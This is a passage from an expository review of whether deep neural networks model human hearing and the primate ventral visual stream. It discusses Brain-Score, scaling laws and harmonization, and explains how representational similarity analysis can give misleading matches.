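| Cochlear filters half as wide | Best thresholds improved slightly, from 0.32% to 0.27% |
| Filters learned in training instead of a simulated ear | Networks did poorly with high-numbered harmonics |
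| Training tones with mostly high-frequency energy | The human pattern reversed (correlation with human results: −0.98) |
| Training without background noise | Networks did poorly when the two lowest harmonics were missing |

The most surprising result is that networks with a normal simulated ear discriminated high-numbered harmonics well, and low-numbered ones badly, when their training tones had mostly high-frequency energy. People show the reverse pattern, which is traditionally explained by cochlear filters being too wide to separate the higher harmonics. The networks' results suggest that people's reliance on low-numbered harmonics is not an inevitable result of how the cochlea works. It probably comes largely from speech and music having most of their energy at low frequencies. In support of this, Saddler and colleagues found that training networks on synthetic tones that shared only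 simple spectral statistics with natural sounds was enough to reproduce the human pattern.

Training sounds also affected results on the transposed-tone test, even though the test couldn't distinguish between the architectures of the original 400 networks, which all passed it. Networks trained on recordings with the low frequencies filtered out did better with transposed tones than with pure tones, the opposite of what people do.

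### Why hearing works as it does, and how

These alterations are good evidence about what shapes pitch perception. Networks made human-like judgments when they had a realistic ear and had to estimate the pitch of natural sounds in noise, and the resemblance weakened or vanished when the researchers removed some of those conditions. Saddler and colleagues call this kind of explanation normative because it explains a behavior as what a system tends to do once it is optimized for a particular task under particular constraints.

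Models that pass human hearing tests are much weaker evidence about which circuit the brain uses. The ten best networks had different numbers of layers and different filters, and Saddler and colleagues averaged their results so that the conclusions wouldn't depend on any one design. If various designs produce similar judgments, we can't tell from those judgments which design the brain uses. The training was also unlike anything in biology, as Saddler and colleagues acknowledge, because no animal learns pitch from a huge set of labeled examples.

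Networks trained to report a sound's fundamental frequency showed some internal similarities to the auditory cortex. Units in their last layer responded to a particular fundamental frequency whichever harmonics were present, like pitch-selective neurons in monkeys. This is not very surprising, given what the networks were trained to do. The units also responded more strongly to tones with low-numbered harmonics, as do pitch-selective neurons in marmosets and pitch-selective areas in people. This second similarity is more interesting because the task did not obviously guarantee it.

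Saddler and colleagues concluded that normal human pitch perception depends on phase locking up to about 3000 Hz, but Oxenham disputes this. Although widening the simulated cochlear filters made little difference to the networks' best thresholds, evidence from people with hearing loss and from animals with naturally wide filters indicates that poorer frequency resolution does affect pitch perception. Oxenham suggests that the networks may have relied on timing because they had complete access to the timing information in the simulated nerve. The brain may not have such complete access. Neurons in the cortex do not phase-lock above a few hundred hertz, so an earlier stage would have to convert the timing information into another form.

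Oxenham also points to a test the networks hadn't been given. People can hear pitch accurately in tones whose harmonics all lie above 8000 Hz, where the auditory nerve probably provides no usable timing. If the networks can't, they and people are probably using different cues. He also says the published comparisons covered fundamental frequencies from only 100 to 300 Hz, less than two of the more than seven octaves of musical pitch. Saddler and colleagues did, however, train their networks on fundamentals up to 1000 Hz.

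Oxenham's objection seems strong as an objection about mechanism. Hearing loss can change more than filter width, so it doesn't perfectly match the alteration in the model, but the animal evidence supports the same conclusion. If he is right, the networks matched people on five classic experiments even though the networks relied mainly on timing and people rely mainly on place. The explanation in terms of natural sounds could still be right, and Oxenham himself thinks the networks support it.

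Later work suggests that the importance of spike timing depends on the task. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, trained networks to locate sounds and recognize speech, varying the precision of spike timing in the simulated nerve. Precise timing made the networks more human-like in both areas, but some tasks required more precision than others. A single answer to whether hearing uses spike timing therefore seems less likely, though this conclusion again assumes that the brain can extract the same information as a network.

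Cochlear implants are devices that stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025) trained networks to recognize words in noise or locate sounds, using simulated nerve responses from either normal hearing or an implant. Comparing these networks with implant users tests mechanism better than most alterations to a model's ear, because some people actually hear through the altered input. The paper notes, however, that audio networks of this type still differ significantly from humans. Auditory metamers, which are different sounds that a system treats as the same, reveal some of these differences.

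### Which networks predict the auditory cortex?

Kell and colleagues had shown that one network could predict cortical responses well. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, asked how common this is. They tested nine publicly available networks and 14 of their own on two sets of brain data, according to Trafton in *Deep neural networks show promise as models of human hearing*. Most of the networks predicted responses to natural sounds better than the standard hand-built model of the cortex did. Shuffling the networks' weights made the predictions much worse, so the success depends on what the networks learned, not just on their architecture.

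Networks trained in background noise also predicted cortical responses better than those trained without it, which fits the results for pitch. Networks trained on speech tasks were best at predicting the parts of the cortex that respond selectively to speech, and networks trained on several tasks gave the best predictions overall. In most of the networks, earlier stages matched primary auditory cortex and later stages matched the areas beyond it. No hearing test could provide this evidence about internal processing, but it supports only a rough correspondence in order and doesn't establish that each stage of the network computes what the matching area computes. Since many different networks predict the cortex fairly well, good predictions also don't single out one of them as the right model.

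Functional MRI is slow and averages over many neurons, so recordings from individual cells are a useful check. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* (2024) used networks trained for speech recognition to predict how many times neurons in squirrel monkeys spiked in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. For some neurons, the networks' intermediate layers accounted for essentially all of the variance that any model could explain.

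All these predictions depend on a fitted mapping from a model to the brain, which can mislead. In one study, researchers predicted the firing of neurons in ferrets' auditory cortex by fitting a separate mapping for each of several models of the ear, and concluded that the cortex performs a very simple transformation of its input. Osses Vecchi and colleagues reply that it is hard to know whether the simplicity comes from the cortex or from the operations in the fitted mapping.

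Newer studies compare networks with people on a wider range of behavior. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025) describes networks that output a probability for each possible location or pitch instead of a single answer. The networks' uncertainty reproduced people's confidence in their own judgments. A model could easily have given the right answers without reproducing that confidence. The pitch network used a simpler simulated ear than Saddler and colleagues used in 2021.

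Alavilli and McDermott (2026), in *From sound to source*, measured how well people recognize everyday sounds when the sounds are distorted or several play at once. Networks trained on mixtures of sounds came close to human accuracy and had difficulty in many of the same conditions. Traditional models of the cochlea and auditory cortex, also trained to recognize the sounds, matched people less well. At least among these networks, those with larger training sets both behaved more like people and predicted brain responses better.

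## Do networks that recognize objects as people do also resemble the ventral stream?

Since 2014, vision researchers have compared hundreds of networks with the ventral stream. Among networks that are poor at recognizing objects, the more accurate ones also predict ventral stream activity better. This relationship mostly disappears once networks are good at recognition, even when their judgments keep getting more human-like.

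### Better recognition, better predictions of IT

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' IT cortex while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed an animal, boat, car, chair, face, fruit, plane or table. The object's position, size and angle varied a lot, and the background was unrelated to the object, so a network couldn't rely on cues such as water to identify a boat.

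The researchers ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. The networks had one to three layers and differed in 57 settings, such as the thresholds of their units. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs and counted how often it categorized new images correctly. To measure how well each network predicted IT, they fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to each recording site's responses to some of the images, then compared the sum with the site's responses to the rest.

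Among 2,016 networks with random settings, recognition performance and the ability to predict IT responses had a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.78 among another 2,043 networks from an automated search for good recognition, although the search used no neural data. The best of these networks predicted IT responses as well as networks from a separate search that selected for predicting IT directly.

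Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network that matched human performance on the recognition tasks. It accounted for 48.5 percent of the explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its middle layers also predicted V4 responses well.

The network must have captured something about IT besides its responses to categories. Yamins and colleagues compared it with an imaginary observer that knows the category of every image and nothing else, and the observer predicted IT better than chance but much worse than the network did. Architecture alone doesn't explain the network's success either, since many networks of the same general type predicted IT badly. The link between recognition and IT is therefore a finding about layered, vaguely brain-like networks, and it gives no reason to expect that every system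 that recognizes objects would predict IT this well.

### How Brain-Score computes its scores

The next question was whether the link would hold as networks improved. Researchers usually measured improvement by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which a network's first guess is correct. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, gets about 58 percent, and by 2018 the best networks were above 80 percent.

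Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned the comparison with brains into a public benchmark, Brain-Score, to which anyone can submit a network. They assumed that the networks most functionally similar to the brain will contain the most brain-like mechanisms. This is close to the conditional that Guest and Martin object to, although their preprint also describes networks more cautiously, as experimentally testable hypotheses about mechanisms.

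The original Brain-Score was the average of a V4 score, an IT score and a behavioral score. (It now has scores for V1 and V2 as well, according to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).) The neural scores used recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, in two monkeys that had seen each of 2,560 images about 50 times. For each area, the calculation goes like this:

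1. Run the images through the network, record the activity of one layer, and compress it to 1,000 numbers per image.
2. Using some of the images, fit the weights of a linear mapping from this activity to each neuron's responses.
3. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.
4. Take the median correlation over all the neurons in the area, and average it over several ways of dividing up the images.
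5. Repeat for other layers and keep the best result.

The behavioral data came from 1,472 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects, one of which had been in it. The test covers 240 images and 24 kinds of object. So that a network can take the test, the researchers train a classifier on its last layer before the output, using 2,160 other images. If the picture shows a dog and the wrong answer is a bear, the network's score for that choice is

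p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear))

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each object. The researchers convert these scores to d′, a standard measure of how well an observer can tell two things apart, which reduces the effect of a general preference for one answer. They then subtract the average for each pair of objects and correlate what remains with the same figures for people.

The subtraction makes the test much harder to pass. Almost any system will confuse dogs with bears more often than with zebras, and without the subtraction a network could score well just by matching people on that broad pattern. With the subtraction, a network scores well only if the particular pictures of dogs that are hard for people are also hard for it. A network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

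Some of the 2018 results show how loosely the scores are related:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V4 | IT | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.497 |

ResNet-101 had the most human-like behavior of any network tested, far ahead of AlexNet, yet it predicted IT no better than AlexNet did. PNASNet was the most accurate on ImageNet but came 13th overall. People did clearly better than PNASNet on 35 percent of the 5,520 combinations of an image and a wrong answer, and clearly worse on another 4 percent. Both kinds of difference lowered PNASNet's behavioral score.

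ImageNet accuracy and overall Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92 among networks below 70 percent accuracy, but no significant correlation among networks above it. Behavior and IT prediction were also closely correlated (0.86) across the whole collection, which included many weak networks. So a network that behaves very unlike a person is probably a poor model of IT. But among the better networks, the behavioral score is much less useful for identifying the best model of IT.

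The noise ceilings in the table are also probably too high. They measure how consistently a neuron responds to repeats of the same image. Cao and Yamins prefer a ceiling based on how well one monkey's neurons predict another's. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling could be lower, but they couldn't estimate it from two monkeys. A network with an IT score of 0.606 may therefore be closer to the real limit than the ceiling of 0.817 suggests.

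### Six hundred networks trained alike

Published networks differ in size, architecture, training data and training method all at once, so it's hard to tell which difference matters. To address this, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks themselves in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They used six architecture families, including convolutional ResNets and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. They made many of the networks wider, narrower, deeper or shallower than usual. The training images came from ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. They trained some networks on all the images and others on as few as one per category.

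Gokce and Schrimpf then scored the networks on Brain-Score tests for V1, V2, V4, IT and behavior, dividing each score by the highest possible value. They fitted a curve to the relationship between these scores and the amount of computation used in training:

behavioral alignment = 1 − 1.4C^−0.06

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in units of 10^13. If C is 10^6, for example, C^−0.06 is 10^−0.36, or about 0.44. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 0.61, so behavioral alignment is about 0.39. Doing the same for neural alignment, and for a network with 10,000 times as much training, gives:

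| C | Operations | Behavioral alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^19 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10^10 | 10^23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The extra computation adds 0.26 to behavioral alignment and only 0.05 to neural alignment. As computation (C) grows without limit, the behavioral curve approaches 1, a perfect score, and the neural curve approaches 0.48.

The prediction of perfect behavioral alignment is a very long extrapolation on a single benchmark. The largest of these networks needs 1.7 × 10^17 operations for one pass through its training images, according to a follow-up paper, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026). Training takes perhaps a few hundred passes, each with about three times as many operations because the weights have to change too. That would make C around 10^7, so the second row of the table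 is already about a thousand times beyond the data. According to the formula, halving the remaining gap in behavioral alignment takes about 100,000 times as much computation, and a score of 0.9 would take roughly 10^32 operations. The curve is so flat that the data probably couldn't distinguish a limit of 1 from a somewhat lower one. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested. Even a perfect score would only mean agreement with people on 240 images of 24 kinds of object, which is far from behavioral equivalence over everything people can see.

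The evidence that neural alignment flattens is stronger, because the networks had already covered most of the distance to 0.48. Neural alignment also flattened with SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to recognize when two altered images come from the same photograph. More computation improved alignment with behavior most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1, so the later stages of the ventral stream gained more than the earlier ones. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, as total computation C grows, the number of images should increase roughly in proportion to C^0.7 and the size of the network in proportion to C^0.3.

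Some of the resemblance comes from a network's architecture rather than from learning. Convolutional networks such as ResNets had fairly high neural alignment before training, when they couldn't recognize anything. Vision transformers started lower and caught up with enough training data. The training images also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places had lower neural alignment than the curve for general object collections would predict, and training on handwritten digits barely improved alignment. A neural score therefore reflects the architecture and the training images as well as how the network has learned to recognize objects.

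### A plateau or a decline?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, are more pessimistic. In the Brain-Score data, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT better, up to about 70 percent accuracy, where they explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT worse.

They found a similar reversal in hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library. To compare these networks with people, they used a corrected version of ImageNet in which five people had labeled most of the test images. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. But EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

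The two studies disagree partly because they plot different things. Linsley and colleagues plotted IT prediction against accuracy and drew their trend through the networks that predicted IT best at each level of accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf plotted alignment against computation, and their alignment score combined IT with three other areas that may not follow the same trend. The formula they fitted, 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16, also can't decrease as computation (C) grows, so a mild decline among the largest networks would have appeared as a plateau. The curve alone is therefore weak evidence against a decline, although their direct comparison of neural alignment with accuracy levels off too.

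The studies also used different networks. Many of those in the TIMM library had trained on huge collections of captioned images from the internet before learning ImageNet, and engineers had adjusted them for years to raise their accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their curves to networks trained only on ImageNet or EcoSet. If newer data or training methods push networks away from brain-like solutions, a study that leaves them out won't detect it. But published networks differ in many ways at once, which makes the cause of the decline hard to isolate. Linsley and colleagues found that none of the factors they examined, including the number of parameters, the architecture and the training data, explained the differences in neural alignment among the more accurate networks.

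A 2026 follow-up by Gokce and colleagues helps to settle this. They added 12 larger networks from TIMM to the earlier collection and tested them all on eight sets of brain data. Three sets came from electrodes in monkeys and five from people, recorded with functional MRI or with sensors outside the head that detect the brain's electrical or magnetic activity. Neural alignment leveled off in every type of recording. The added networks fell close to the curves fitted to the smaller ones, even though the largest took about 5,000 times as much computation as the largest in the original collection, by the same rough measure, and some had learned from captions or without labels.

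So the plateau, unlike the behavioral curve, has survived a test well outside the original range. Twelve networks can't rule out a decline among hundreds, which may be real for some recordings of IT, but a plateau seems the safer general conclusion. Either way, once a network is reasonably good at ImageNet, making it better at ImageNet no longer makes it a noticeably better model of the ventral stream.

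### Which parts of the image matter

Linsley and colleagues think that networks have found ways to recognize objects that don't depend on the features people use. To find out what people use, they made an online game called ClickMe, in which players highlight the parts of a photograph that would help a "student", a neural network, recognize the object. Different players marked very similar regions, and these helped people recognize the object more than regions that merely stood out.

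A comparable map for a network shows how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. The closest match to the human maps came from a ResNet trained to resist adversarial images, ones that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Its maps captured about half the variance in the human ones. More accurate networks matched people less well because they relied more on things like background texture, and sometimes even on watermarks. (Whether such networks also make unhuman mistakes is a separate question, which researchers study with measures such as error consistency.)

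*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found the same kind of mismatch between networks and neural recordings. The recordings came from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The experimenters had shown a monkey each image in up to 256 positions to map which parts of the image drove the neurons. Faces, other objects and the surroundings in which faces usually appear all produced strong responses. In accurate networks such as a large ResNet, even the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. Across 135 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to predict IT less well, and neither training without labels nor training against adversarial images made a difference.

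The researchers then tried to correct the mismatch through a training method called harmonization. Ordinary training reduces a network's classification error. Harmonization reduces a sum:

classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The constant λ sets how much the maps count. The full formula also includes a standard penalty on large weights. The method compares the maps at several degrees of blurring, so a network must match people on both the general region and the details. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, using ClickMe maps for 200,000 images.

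The harmonized networks predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings, which came from two areas in one monkey and one area in another. They also kept their accuracy on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the conflict between accuracy and predicting IT can be avoided. It also suggests that the conflict came more from training than from architecture, since the researchers harmonized standard architectures.

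The maps used in harmonization came from people's behavior, but they improved the networks' predictions of neural activity in monkeys, which was not part of the training data. So behavioral data can carry information about what happens inside the visual system, if the data are detailed enough to show which parts of an image matter and not just which object someone chose. However, each monkey saw only 14 different images, and the recordings came from small, face-selective parts of IT. Matching maps also don't imply matching mechanisms, because two systems can both rely on a dog's snout and process it in completely different ways.

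### How much of the gap is in the measurement?

A neural score depends on both the network and the weights that connect its units to the neurons. Those weights are fitted to pairs of images and brain responses. Gokce and colleagues found that using more pairs raised the scores steadily, and by more than anything else they tried. If the trend continues, the scores would level off above 0.9 for one large set of monkey recordings and at around 0.8 for one of the fMRI sets. With existing data, a linear mapping already gives an average score of 0.80 on those monkey recordings.

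The figure of 0.48 from the 2025 study depends on the recordings used and on how many images were available for fitting the weights, so it is not a general limit on how much a network can resemble the ventral stream. The tests for V1 and V2, for example, used only 315 images. The leveling off is more robust than the value of 0.48, since it appeared in all eight datasets and with other similarity measures.

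Training the networks directly on brain recordings helped little. A small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The gains usually carried over to other sets of recordings, including those from different kinds of equipment, so the network wasn't just fitting the quirks of one experiment. More recordings produced larger gains, with no sign yet of leveling off. Gokce and colleagues therefore think the plateau reflects the limits of ordinary image training rather than of the architectures.

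Replacing the linear mapping with a more flexible one, part of which all the subjects shared, raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.527 without any change to the networks. It is also unclear whether a linear mapping can identify the right model. Gokce and colleagues say that better predictions don't by themselves establish a shared mechanism.

### Comparing decisions between monkeys and networks

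One way to compare a network with a brain without fitting one to the other is to estimate separately the decision each would make about the same image, then compare the decisions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) did this with recordings from V4 and IT of two monkeys shown 3,200 images.

For cars and boats, for example, the researchers reduce the activity of a monkey's neurons to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the two categories. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable, with clear cars at one end, clear boats at the other, and doubtful cases in between. They do the same with a network's activity, then correlate the two sets of positions.

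They calculate the correlation separately within each category, so getting the categories right isn't enough. Two systems score highly only if they agree about which cars look most like boats. Qian and colleagues average the results over all pairs of categories and correct for noise. To do this, they split each system's neurons or units into random halves and calculate

corrected correlation = (correlation between systems) / (correlation between halves of the same system)

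where each part is an average over the possible pairings of halves.

The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, while the 43 networks trained on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys. The more accurate of these networks tended to resemble the monkeys less (r = −0.70 between accuracy and similarity). Networks trained on larger collections of images averaged 0.24.

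This decline resembles the one that Linsley and colleagues found, and it appears here even among networks trained on the same images. It may depend on which layer is compared with the brain, though. Qian and colleagues took each network's activity from the layer just before its output, whereas Brain-Score searches for the layer that fits best. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes attempts to identify which image a person was looking at by matching their brain activity to a network's features. Larger networks did consistently better with features from the best intermediate layer, but not with features from the final layer. The last layers of highly accurate networks may be specialized for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while their middle layers remain about as brain-like as those of less accurate networks.

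The comparison between animals also rests on a single pair of monkeys and about 100 neurons from each. The monkeys were only looking, not making decisions, and the decision variable is what an ideal linear readout of their neurons would have used. This makes 0.57 a rough target, but the gap between 0.57 and 0.29 is still large. It's also harder to attribute the gap to a poorly fitted mapping, because no weights connect the networks to the brains.

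Qian and colleagues also tested nine networks trained to resist adversarial images. These networks agreed closely with one another despite their different architectures, with an average correlation of 0.69, but their correlation with the monkeys was 0.27.

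## What does representational similarity analysis measure, and when does it mislead?

Like the method Qian and colleagues used, representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network without fitting one to the other. It uses the whole pattern of activity, but only to work out which images evoke similar patterns. Grujičić and Illari write in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* that researchers have most often used RSA and linear mapping to compare networks with the brain.

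### How to calculate an RSA score

1. Show the same images to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each image evokes. A pattern is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, fMRI voxel or network unit.
2. For every pair of images, compute the distance between the two patterns. A common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them.
3. Put the distances in a table with a row and a column for each image. This table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Make one for each system.
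4. Correlate the entries of the two RDMs. Each distance appears twice and the diagonal contains only zeros, so use only the entries above the diagonal.
5. Compare the result with a noise ceiling. With several subjects, one estimate is how well each person's RDM correlates with the average RDM of the others.

With n images there are n(n − 1)/2 distances to correlate, which comes to 4,186 for a set of 92.

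How different two response patterns appear depends on the choice of distance. Suppose three neurons respond to a pear at rates of 1, 2 and 3, and to an orange at rates of 2, 4 and 6. The patterns are perfectly correlated, so the correlation distance is 0. The Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them, is √(1² + 2² + 3²), or about 3.7. The results differ because Euclidean distance, unlike correlation distance, depends on how strongly the neurons respond overall.

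The rows and columns of an RDM stand for images, so an RDM from 100 neurons is the same size as one from a layer of 100,000 units, and the two can be compared without matching units to neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry* (2013), call this the "representational dissimilarity trick" and note that finding such a match generally takes a separate set of data.

Researchers call the arrangement of distances a system's representational geometry. This geometry does not determine what individual neurons respond to. For example, two units that each respond to a suitable mixture of shape and texture can produce exactly the same Euclidean distances as one unit that responds only to shape and another that responds only to texture. But the geometry limits what the rest of the system can easily extract from the activity. A linear decoder reads out activity along one direction,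 and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the full set of distances captures the information available along every such direction, provided the noise is equal in all of them.

### Monkeys, people and networks

RSA became popular partly because it could compare species. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured IT cortex responses to 92 images of real-world objects, using fMRI in people and electrodes in monkeys. The two species' RDMs matched closely. In both, animate and inanimate objects evoked separate clusters of patterns, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters within the animate one. The similarities between individual images within a category also matched.

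Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) then compared 37 computer models with IT in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. The best was a deep network trained on over a million labeled photographs, but it didn't fully explain the IT data. To close the gap, they reweighted the network's features and added new ones that separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from everything else. The models trained without labels mostly failed to reproduce the clusters in IT.

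In 2015 Kriegeskorte wrote that deep networks learn internal representations "highly similar" to those in IT. Similarity measured by RSA doesn't imply that networks and brains recognize objects from the same features of an image.

### Shape and texture

One hypothetical system codes only shape, and another codes only texture. In each system, the distance between two images is 0 if they match on the feature it codes and 1 if they don't.

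First give both systems several pictures of smooth balls and furry cubes. Any two pictures with the same shape also have the same texture, so the two RDMs are identical and correlate at 1. Now use four pictures that combine each shape with each texture:

| Pair of images | Distance in the shape system | Distance in the texture system |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ball, furry ball | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth cube, furry cube | 0 | 1 |
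| Smooth ball, smooth cube | 1 | 0 |
| Furry ball, furry cube | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth ball, furry cube | 1 | 1 |
| Furry ball, smooth cube | 1 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9, and their covariance is −1/9. The correlation is therefore −0.5. Neither system has changed, only the pictures. (The score is below zero because the set is so small that no two pictures match on both features. With ten different pictures of each combination, it would be about −0.03.)

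Shape and texture are confounded in the first set of pictures. For a confound to mislead RSA, it must predict the category, and the distances between categories must be similar for both features.

### Networks that rely on one pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of false match in real networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They took photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships, and changed a single pixel in each, at a position that depended on the category. They then trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on the altered photographs. The resulting networks classified these photographs perfectly, but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing. A normally trained network did equally well with and without the pixel.

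The researchers chose the pixel positions using the normal network's RDM. If that network had similar patterns for cats and dogs, for example, they put the cat pixel near the dog pixel. When both kinds of network were tested on the altered photographs, the RSA score between them was close to the noise ceiling. Other networks relied just as heavily on a single pixel, but in positions unrelated to the normal network's RDM, and their RSA scores with the normal network were much lower. The high score therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels, not from a shared way of recognizing objects.

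Dujmović and colleagues use the term "mimic effect" for a high RSA score between systems that use different features, and "modulation effect" for the score's dependence on the choice of images.

They found both effects with brain recordings too. Using 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from monkey IT, they replaced the single pixel with a white patch five pixels wide. When the patch positions followed IT's RDM, networks that relied entirely on the patch were as similar to IT as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the original images.

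Their final experiment partly answers the objection that no real confound would be so carefully arranged. They returned to the 92 images from 2008 and positioned the pixels by hand according to category, without using brain data. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top and those for animate objects near the bottom, with the pixels for faces close together. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as networks trained normally did. With random positions, the match was significantly worse. Many ordinary features could have the same effect, because dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes in color and texture as well as in shape.

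The comparisons with brains have a weakness, though, because the monkeys and people had seen the images without patches or pixels. When the patch networks received the same unaltered images as the monkeys, their RSA scores were low. An ordinary RSA study uses the same images for both systems, so these particular networks would have scored low in one. A natural confound such as texture would be present for both systems, which would make it harder to detect.

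Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that confounds explain any published match. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they argue that such confounds probably exist in the image sets researchers use. Some indirect evidence supports this. Certain networks rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape, yet networks of the same kinds have RDMs that resemble human IT.

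### Agreement about categories

When an image set has clear categories, two systems can also get a high score mostly by separating those categories, even if they differ in which dogs they represent as similar. This can happen because most pairs consist of images from different categories. If 3,200 images fall into eight equal categories, about seven-eighths of all pairs do.

*Dogs aren’t Cars* criticizes centered kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA that uses the similarity between each pair of patterns instead of the distance. In its comparison of vision networks, those that matched one another most closely under CKA had the lowest capacity. This is odd if CKA is supposed to identify networks that have converged on a rich, shared representation of the world.

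Analyzing each category separately removes the effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also found agreement about individual images within a category in their 2008 study, and this agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared representation than the division between animate and inanimate objects. It can still come from a confound, for example if shape and texture also vary together among dogs.

### The case for RSA

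RSA ignores which neurons produce the differences between activity patterns. Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen defend this because a brain area reading activity from IT may need only the distances between the patterns. Dujmović and colleagues agree that ignoring individual neurons is useful, but they object that an RDM also omits which image features produced the distances, and someone studying how vision works usually wants to know that.

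A more radical defense, called holism, is that a representation is just a set of similarities. Two systems with the same RDM then represent the images in the same way by definition. But whether two systems share a representation would depend on which images are tested. The shape and texture systems would have the same representation for the first set of pictures and different representations for the second, which is strange because neither system has changed. A holist could reply that only the geometry over all possible images counts, but then a match on 92 images covers only a small sample of them.

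Confounds also affect other methods. If shape and texture always go together, a linear mapping from the texture system will predict the shape system perfectly, so replacing RSA with regression would not help. Dujmović and colleagues say they object to the inferences people draw from RSA, not to the method itself.

### Better experiments and better estimates

The most direct remedy is to vary the features independently, as in the set of four pictures. An experimenter can then work out the RDMs that a pure shape system and a pure texture system would have, and see which is closer to the brain's. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this use of RSA because each candidate RDM comes from an explicit hypothesis. Varying features independently is much harder with photographs, which differ in too many ways for anyone to cross them all. The researchers also suggest testing many sets of images, including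 images chosen because rival models make conflicting predictions about them.

Noise also makes patterns look further apart than they are, a problem that better estimates of distance solve. Suppose two images evoke the same response in 100 voxels, but every measurement contains independent noise with a variance of 1. The squared distance between the measured patterns will average 200, although the true distance is 0. If the noise is greater for some images than for others, it can change which pairs appear most alike.

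Cross-validation removes this bias. The experimenter shows each image at least twice and calculates

d² = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

where a₁ and b₁ are the patterns for images a and b in one set of measurements, and a₂ and b₂ are the patterns in another. The dot means multiplying the two differences voxel by voxel and adding up the results. Because the noise in the two sets is independent, its contribution averages out to zero. Individual estimates can be negative, and researchers should keep the negative values, since dropping them would bring the bias back. It also helps to give less weight to noisy voxels and to allow for noise that neighboring voxels share.

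The 4,186 distances among 92 images are not independent, because each image contributes to 91 of them. Researchers can test whether one model outperforms another by repeatedly resampling the images and subjects and measuring how much the difference between the models varies. Resampling both at once overestimates the uncertainty, so researchers need to correct the calculation.

These improvements make estimates of the RDM more reliable, but they don't remove confounds. The example with smooth balls and furry cubes was confounded even though it had no noise.

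### Identical functions with different RDMs

RSA can also be wrong in the opposite direction, giving a low score to networks that do the same thing. For example, a network might have two hidden ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. One is active (1) for cubes and inactive (0) for balls, and the other is active for furry objects and inactive for smooth ones.

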